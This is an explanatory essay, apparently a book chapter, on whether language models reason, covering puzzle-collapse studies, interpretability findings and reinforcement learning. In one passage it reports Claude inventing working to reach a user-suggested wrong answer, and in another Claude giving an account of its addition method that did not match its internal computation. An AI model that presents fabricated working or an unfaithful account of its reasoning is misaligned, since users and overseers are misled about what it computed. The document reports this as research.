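"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on puzzles of varying size, comparing versions that wrote a long chain of thought with versions that didn't. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better. On medium-sized ones, the chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero for both versions.

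Two other findings seemed to show that the failures weren't due only to the puzzles' difficulty. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the researchers put a correct method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

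Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across, yet the Apple team had counted every such attempt as a failure. The objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs in a revised version of their paper.

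Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their output limit, or predicted that they would. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The table shows the resulting solution lengths and the chance of a perfect answer if each move has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
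|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73 per cent |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28 per cent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8 per cent |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6 per cent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically none |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically none |

An answer for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed the puzzles with more than 12. But the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, where the answer needs only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models had ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." That may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first wrong move was typically around the 40th of 255. If a model had only stopped early, the moves it did give would have been correct.

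Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the moves did worse, and often went back and forth without end.

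The results for River Crossing were quite different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This puzzle can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with the right agent, and all 100 pairs get across in 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with boats for two, which can get at most three pairs across. Three pairs in a boat for two is the 11-move puzzle that the Apple team's models had mostly failed, so that failure was a weakness of particular models in early 2025.

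The finding that models collapse on Tower of Hanoi holds up against the criticism, but the explanation in terms of fundamental barriers doesn't. As the last column of the table shows, a solver that knows the right method but gets one move in a hundred wrong would go from mostly succeeding at 5 disks to almost always failing at 9. LeCun's argument uses the same arithmetic, which fits this puzzle better than it fits most writing because one illegal move spoils the whole answer. Such mistakes would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, if the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues objected that the collapse remained when they set the temperature of one DeepSeek model to zero. That removes random choices between moves, but a model can still rank the wrong move first.

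A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. At a constant error rate, the first mistake would have come at about the same point in both puzzles. The shorter chains of thought on harder puzzles also need another explanation, such as a learned habit of giving up.

### Tests of newer models

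Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again report sharp drops in performance beyond a certain puzzle size, often of more than 50 per cent. They had proposed in advance that performance would decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning algorithmically, and that an abrupt collapse would indicate pattern-matching. But their description of Tower of Hanoi includes the formula used for the last column of the table above. That formula predicts a sharp collapse even for a solver that follows the right algorithm, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish reasoning from pattern-matching.

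Evidence from the Blocks World puzzle is more encouraging. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro still performed well on a disguised version of the puzzle, which makes it less likely that the model was relying on familiar wording. The length of its output also grew in proportion to the complexity of the plans, whereas the models in the Apple study had begun to write less.

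In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* ("OOD" means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data), Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) went further in ruling out memory. They generated random logical formulas with many terms. A term passes if its switch is on and three particular inputs out of 12 are all 1, and the formula returns 1 if an odd number of terms pass. The model receives the terms discovered so far and 32 examples of inputs and outputs. To identify the next term, it must first cancel out the effect of every known term. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right less than half a per cent of the time.

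| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Both were strong models in 2026, but their performance collapsed without tools. With 127 known terms, about half are switched on in each example, so the model has to make about 2,000 small checks before it can start looking for the new term, and one mistake may spoil the result. Both models were nearly perfect when they had a program to do the checking, which suggests that they could work out what to do but couldn't do that many checks without one. Koplow and colleagues conclude that writing and running code plays a crucial role in reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

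Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools, arguing that a maths teacher who sets an integration problem wants to test the student's understanding, which software would hide. This is a fair objection for Tower of Hanoi, because programs that solve it are common in training data. Lawsen reported in his reply that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for 15 disks, but the models could have recited the program, and he had run only a few trials. The random formulas are a better test because the models can't have seen the answers, though they have certainly seen programs that evaluate logical formulas.

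### Invented languages

The tests described so far start with a familiar task and look for a loss of accuracy. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead looked for any success on tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. They tested what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, after the phrase from Bender and colleagues' paper. This hypothesis holds that superficial regularities, such as which tokens tend to occur together and which surface patterns of syntax are common, can explain everything a model writes.

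They described rules for fictional languages in plain English, without giving examples of the output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a Llama-3 model that had only been pretrained, and Qwen3 both with and without a chain of thought, and collected 50 answers per rule from each. All of these models were well behind the best available in 2026. The researchers chose simpler systems partly because success by a model with little post-training would be stronger evidence about next-token prediction itself.

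One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt contained these pairs, but the model had to write an ordinary story. In another, the model had to write a story in a new language built from the same pairs. If models simply repeat text from the prompt, both prompts should produce about the same number of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57 per cent after the second. The pretrained Llama model showed no reliable difference.

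Another rule required models to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb and mark it with "-qw". When the researchers specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs. Nearby verbs in ordinary English tend to be related, so the instruction went against a strong statistical pattern.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copied the ending got the tense wrong. Another task used digits and punctuation so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with a chain of thought occasionally got the translations exactly right. On the version with digits, its typical answer scored 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3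 scored 0.

An exact translation is very strong evidence against the hypothesis as Zimmerman and colleagues define it. The correct answers are strings that hardly anyone would ever write, and the team searched eight large collections of training text and found nothing relevant. All the models also did better than random strings on the easier translation task, but this is weaker evidence because a model that copied fragments of the prompt would do so too. The claim that the hypothesis fails even for models with no post-training depends on Llama-3, which had the least convincing results.

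The hypothesis is also narrower than many critics' view. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that if "pattern" includes abstract patterns, almost everything a model does is pattern-matching, and they say they haven't shown that models reason. The tasks also don't test Bender and Koller's claim that meaning connects language with something outside it. The prompts define these languages entirely in English text, so a model can follow the rules whether or not it connects the word "cat" with the animal.

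### Competence, performance and human error

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar but may have run out of memory or attention. Similarly, a model may fail a test of an ability it has. For example, it may miscount the letters in "strawberry" even if it can count.

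Some of the experiments above test such explanations. If models fail at long puzzles because small mistakes build up, doing the calculation for them should help, and it did in the experiment with random formulas. Asking for a few moves at a time should help if the problem is the length of the answer, but it didn't help much with Tower of Hanoi. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this method on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Models receive the best strategy and write down both the move and the resulting position at every step, so the researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one. The reason for a failure may not matter to someone who needs all 255 moves to be right.

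A success is just as hard to interpret. A model might cross the river with 100 pairs by planning, by noticing that a simple routine works or by remembering the routine from a puzzle book. Changing the task can rule out these explanations one at a time, as the translation without shared characters ruled out copying from the prompt. Reading the chain of thought is of limited help, because the written steps may not be the ones that produce the answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* treats the orderly steps in Gemini's working as evidence that it solves Blocks World by a step-by-step procedure. But Højer cites a 2025 study in which nonsensical chains of thought still improved models' results on certain tasks.

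Finally, a drop in a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same altered task. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent when a problem becomes less familiar. If people's accuracy falls from 95 to 65, the new version is probably just harder. If theirs stays at 94, the model depends on familiarity in a way that people don't. Most of the studies above compare models with other models, with their own scores on the familiar version or with chance, so they can't distinguish these cases.

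The conditions for people and models also have to match. A person solving Tower of Hanoi can usually see the disks, while a model has only the text it has written. A fairer comparison would have people write out all 255 moves for 8 disks on paper, without the puzzle in front of them, and fail any attempt with an illegal move. If most people failed, they could still be reasoning, so the same result wouldn't show that a model wasn't reasoning.

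## What researchers find inside trained models

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned from so many texts about both cities that it could go straight from Dallas to Austin. Both processes give the same answer, so researchers look inside the model for a representation of Texas to help determine which one it used.

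As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every activation, but a single one rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers interpret activations mainly by probing and intervention.

### Reading activations and changing them

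To probe for Texas, researchers run the model on many sentences about cities in known states and record the activations. They train a small separate program, the probe, to identify the state from the activations alone. If the probe also identifies the state correctly for new sentences, the activations contain information about the state.

The model may not use that information, however. Suppose one activation is always 1 for Texas and 0 for California, but every later part of the model multiplies it by zero. A probe that read this activation would always identify the state correctly, yet the model would give the same answers if the activation were removed. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. If the activations contain the numbers 36 and 59, a probe that can add will get 95 from them, even if the model hasn't added anything. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, often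 ones that only compute a weighted sum.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it is running to see how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, as it completed a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the activity they had identified with Texas and inserted the activity for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas would not have had this effect if the model had only been going straight from Dallas to Austin. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was apparently using this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas at the same time.

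Interventions can mislead too, because a strong enough change may put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Lindsey and colleagues had to insert the relevant activity at six times its normal strength to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms. The evidence is most convincing when the output changes to a specific answer that the researchers expected, such as "Sacramento", because random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it.

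### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps, so one move can change squares some distance away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

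The researchers trained probes that could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. They then changed the activations so that a disc appeared to have the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the board to predict moves.

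At first only a fairly complex probe could read the board, which raised the suspicion that the probe was computing part of the layout itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that simple probes worked well if they were trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". This way of recording the board suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board layout.

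In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models also use the board position when they learn something new. They trained several kinds of network on Othello moves, then on small tasks whose answers depended only on the position. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to write out the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently kept as much information about the board as it needed to predict moves.

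Even so, learning to predict moves helped with other questions about the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 95.6 per cent accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained on that task from scratch.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet offers a simple test of planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

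When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the earlier part of the line to suit the new ending. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about boxes of books, for instance, it described the shelves as "vibrant and green".

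The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planning in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) object that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. They devised a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

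To push models from one rhyme to another, Maar and colleagues averaged each model's activations over many first lines ending in words that rhyme with "pain", and subtracted the average for lines ending in words that rhyme with "sick". They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

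Maar and colleagues also checked whether the middle of the line led up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model supply the last word again. If the middle of the line had nothing to do with the planned rhyme, the model should produce a word rhyming with "brick" no more often than chance. In such tests, every model produced the rhyme more often than chance, and the result was similar for lines written after an intervention.

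The same method worked with questions. When the researchers pushed a model from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, so the coming answer was already affecting the words before it.

This is planning in a modest sense, because the model represents a word that may come later and that representation affects the words it writes first. The results count against the claim that a next-token predictor has no plan at all, but they don't show that it can plan a novel or a research project. Maar and colleagues found the effect even in models that had only been pretrained, though it was stronger after instruction tuning.

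Next-token training can reward this kind of planning. Human poets choose the middle of a line with the rhyme in mind, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the words leading up to it. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment with star-shaped networks, planning did not help the model predict the points after the first, because they were already easy to predict without a plan.

### Counting towards the end of a line

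Some books and computer files have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Suppose a line holds 40 characters, already has 35, and the next word is "elephant". The word and the space before it need nine more characters, so the next token should be a line break. A model receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it can't see the right-hand edge as a person can.

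*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to keep a running count of characters. Its activations represent the count as a position along a curve, with nearby counts at nearby positions. Attention then transforms these curves so that the model can estimate how much room is left before the end of the line.

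To produce a single line break, the model measures a length and compares it with a limit, though a simple rule about word order might sometimes have produced the same output. Scott Alexander cites this finding to argue that "next-token predictor" describes a model's job, not how it thinks.

### Algorithms and bags of rules

The clearest algorithm researchers have found inside a network comes from a much smaller system. In *Progress Measures for Grokking*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and their version used a clock with 113 hours.

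The network had learned to place numbers around a circle and add their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with standard identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network uses several circles with different spacings, because neighbouring numbers on one circle of 113 are hard to tell apart. Early in training it memorised the sums it was shown, and it learned the general method only after much more training. Lindsey and colleagues note that another team found a different circular method, the "Pizza" algorithm, in some networks with other designs, so two networks can give the same correct answers by different methods.

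*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, describes a much less tidy mechanism in four general-purpose language models, mainly Llama3-8B, doing short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. Only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each important layer were needed for good results. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One, for example, responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range.

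No single rule is enough to give the answer, but several together can be. A rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possibilities. If another rule favours numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A third rule favouring numbers below 165 would leave only 158, the correct answer. The model's rules are less strict than this, so they add to the scores of likely answers instead of eliminating the others.

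Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and this drop was larger than on other sums. The models still got some of these sums right because other rules favoured the correct answer. The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation.

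The description depends partly on which patterns the researchers chose to look for. They also point out that these models process a number such as 226 as one token. A model that receives each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits this sum into a rough calculation and an exact one.

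| Part of the calculation | What the model detects | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Combination | A sum near 92 that ends in 5 | The sum is 95 |

This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the answer is 95. A worse estimate with the right last digit would give an answer off by a multiple of ten, such as 85.

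"Pattern-matching" is a fair description of the individual steps. The model recognises that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and has memorised that their sum ends in 5. "Algorithm" also fits, because the steps combine in a definite way to produce a correct sum and would work for many pairs of numbers the model had never seen together. The school method also combines memorised facts with a procedure, since children memorise that 6 + 9 is 15 before they learn to carry the 1.

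We can judge how general the method is by finding where else the model uses it and where it fails. Lindsey and colleagues found the activity for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in some surprising places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the activity with that for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The model was evidently adding, although the reference contained no explicit addition problem.

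The models Nikankin and colleagues studied got some sums wrong that a complete algorithm for addition would get right. Plenty of rules applied to those sums, but apparently the rules didn't raise the right answer's score enough.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found nothing inside the model that matched this account. Claude learned to explain addition from its training text, which contains many descriptions of this school method. It learned to do addition by a separate process, through whatever adjustments to its weights made the right answers more likely. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore weak evidence of what it did, even when the answer is right.

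### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler accurately described the shape of the planets' orbits without knowing what caused it. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which is easy to calculate with Newton's law of gravitation. The force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

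The model predicted the force poorly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on the distance. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law every time.

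The force depends on a planet's mass, and an orbit reveals very little about the mass of a small planet, which could make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this by including two examples of the force from each test system in the extra training. Because the masses don't change within a system, the model only had to work out the effect of distance. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the model failed to recover the law.

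The study shows that a model can predict one kind of data extremely well without learning the general law behind it. That is a serious objection to inferring understanding from a low loss, as in Sutskever's detective novel example. But regularities in the shapes of orbits, like those Kepler described, were enough for the task the model was trained on. Text about physics is different, because it includes Newton's law and many problems that require it.

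Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a list of a planet's positions, with the force values for ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as apply the law, and a physicist might also need a hint to do that.

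### From one token to a long answer

Most of these studies explain how a model produces a single word or number. Many of the systems are small, and the largest, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, was well behind the best models of 2026. Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial product, but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases where it worked, and they say that even these explanations capture a small fraction of what the model was doing.

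Researchers trace a language model's computation indirectly. They build a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret, use it to form a hypothesis, and then test the hypothesis by intervening in the original model. The replacement is imperfect, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Researchers can therefore often see what information the model used but not why the model attended to it.

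The researchers applied the method to a few short chains of thought. In one, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it couldn't do without a calculator. The user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its working to reach the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the root, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change its answer.

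The written steps looked like ordinary working in both cases, and the researchers could confirm which calculation was real only by looking inside the model. But these examples are just a few lines long. A frontier system may write tens of thousands of tokens to solve a hard problem, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and none of these studies traces a calculation of that length.

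## What reinforcement learning and tools add

Models learned to write chains of thought of that length mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers also gave the models tools and software that manages their memory. Some observers conclude that the description "next-token predictor" is now out of date, while others think much of the credit for recent results belongs to something other than the model. To judge either conclusion, we need to know what each addition does.

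### Rewarding the answer instead of the text

In pretraining, the right token at each place is the one that the text contains. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, there is no text to match. A simplified version of a method that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published in 2024 works like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check. It writes several attempts, say eight, one token at a time.
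2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's own reward. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

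Over many problems, this raises the expected reward, which is a sum over all the attempts the model could write:

J = Σ p(attempt) × reward(attempt)

With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the probability that the model answers correctly. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write out a problem make the same mistake and 30 per cent get it right. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, whereas the expected reward is highest when it always answers correctly. Lowering the temperature would make the pretrained model repeat the mistake more often, but rewarding correct answers can remove it.

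The checking program also doesn't specify intermediate steps, so the model can find steps that nobody wrote down for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported using rewards of this kind on a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and it began to recheck its own steps.

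However, the method works only if pretraining, or some other training, has already brought the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in less than 1 per cent of groups of eight.

"Next-token predictor" is out of date as a description of the training objective. The Argument suggests describing chatbots as machines that interpret a text and find the response their creators would most approve of. "Approval" fits training on human ratings, but not training in which a program checks the answer to a sum. The article also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which seems odd for a system that only produces likely text. This argument is weaker, because surprising text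 is a likely continuation of a request for it.

### What the pretrained model could already do

Changing the objective doesn't necessarily give a model new abilities. It may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers study this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

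pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 8 per cent chance (0.99²⁵⁶) of failing all 256 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 92 per cent. This calculation applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest also averages 1 per cent, but more attempts won't raise that figure.

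Training can raise the score for one attempt and lower the score for many. The table shows an invented example with two problems.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models (pretrained only, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights) with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better on mathematics and programming problems with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook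 them. The trained versions solved hardly any problems that the base models never solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions the base model could already reach, and that it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems it could solve. Their results support a reader's claim to The Argument that almost everything was in the base model before post-training began.

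### Lucky answers and longer training

One reply is that lucky guesses can raise scores when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer to a given question. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of them.

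In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) checked many more answers and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on easier tests. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model spots bad arguments.

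Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, pass@128 stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have expected. The original model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so this wasn't a comparison with a base model.

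Experiments with invented tasks show more clearly how a new skill can arise. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two operations in a row. The model became better at applying three or more, which it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions for pairs didn't have this effect. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended what small models pretrained for the study could do when the practice problems were slightly too hard for them, but not when the problems were far out of reach or already easy.

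The distinction between creating an ability and making it reliable is less sharp than the dispute suggests. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any text, including any proof. The claim that the base model could already do something is therefore informative only if the number of attempts, k, is small enough to be practical.

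Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It completes about one attempt in 70,000, so its pass@256 is less than half a per cent. If training raises the success rate per step to 98 per cent, the model completes 36 per cent of its attempts. The model could usually do each step before training, but its ability to solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes. Yue and colleagues could therefore be right about the individual steps even if their critics are right about long problems.

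It is hard to tell which side of this dispute is right about the leading models of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

### What a checker or a database contributes

A high pass@256 is useful only if someone or something can pick out the successful attempt. A person who receives 256 answers, one or two of them correct, may be no better off. A harness that runs a reliable checker on every attempt, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, can return the correct one. With 256 attempts, this turns a model with a 1 per cent success rate into a system with a 92 per cent success rate.

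Lin describes FunSearch, which discovered new mathematical constructions by having a pretrained language model propose candidates and a separate program evaluate them. Lin argues that the novelty comes from the guided search and not from the model alone. But the model and the evaluator both deserve credit, because the evaluator proposes nothing, and if random text replaced the model's suggestions, the search would almost never find anything worth keeping.

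A tool can also supply information the model lacks. GeneGPT connected OpenAI's Codex to databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. According to Lin, GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The model still had to write the right queries and use the results.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The effect of a harness is hardest to interpret when it supplies neither facts nor a checker. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player sees a grid of coloured squares without instructions and must discover by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with humans.

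In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the text available to the model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

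| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points with both at max effort and 45 points with both at high. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column mean little.

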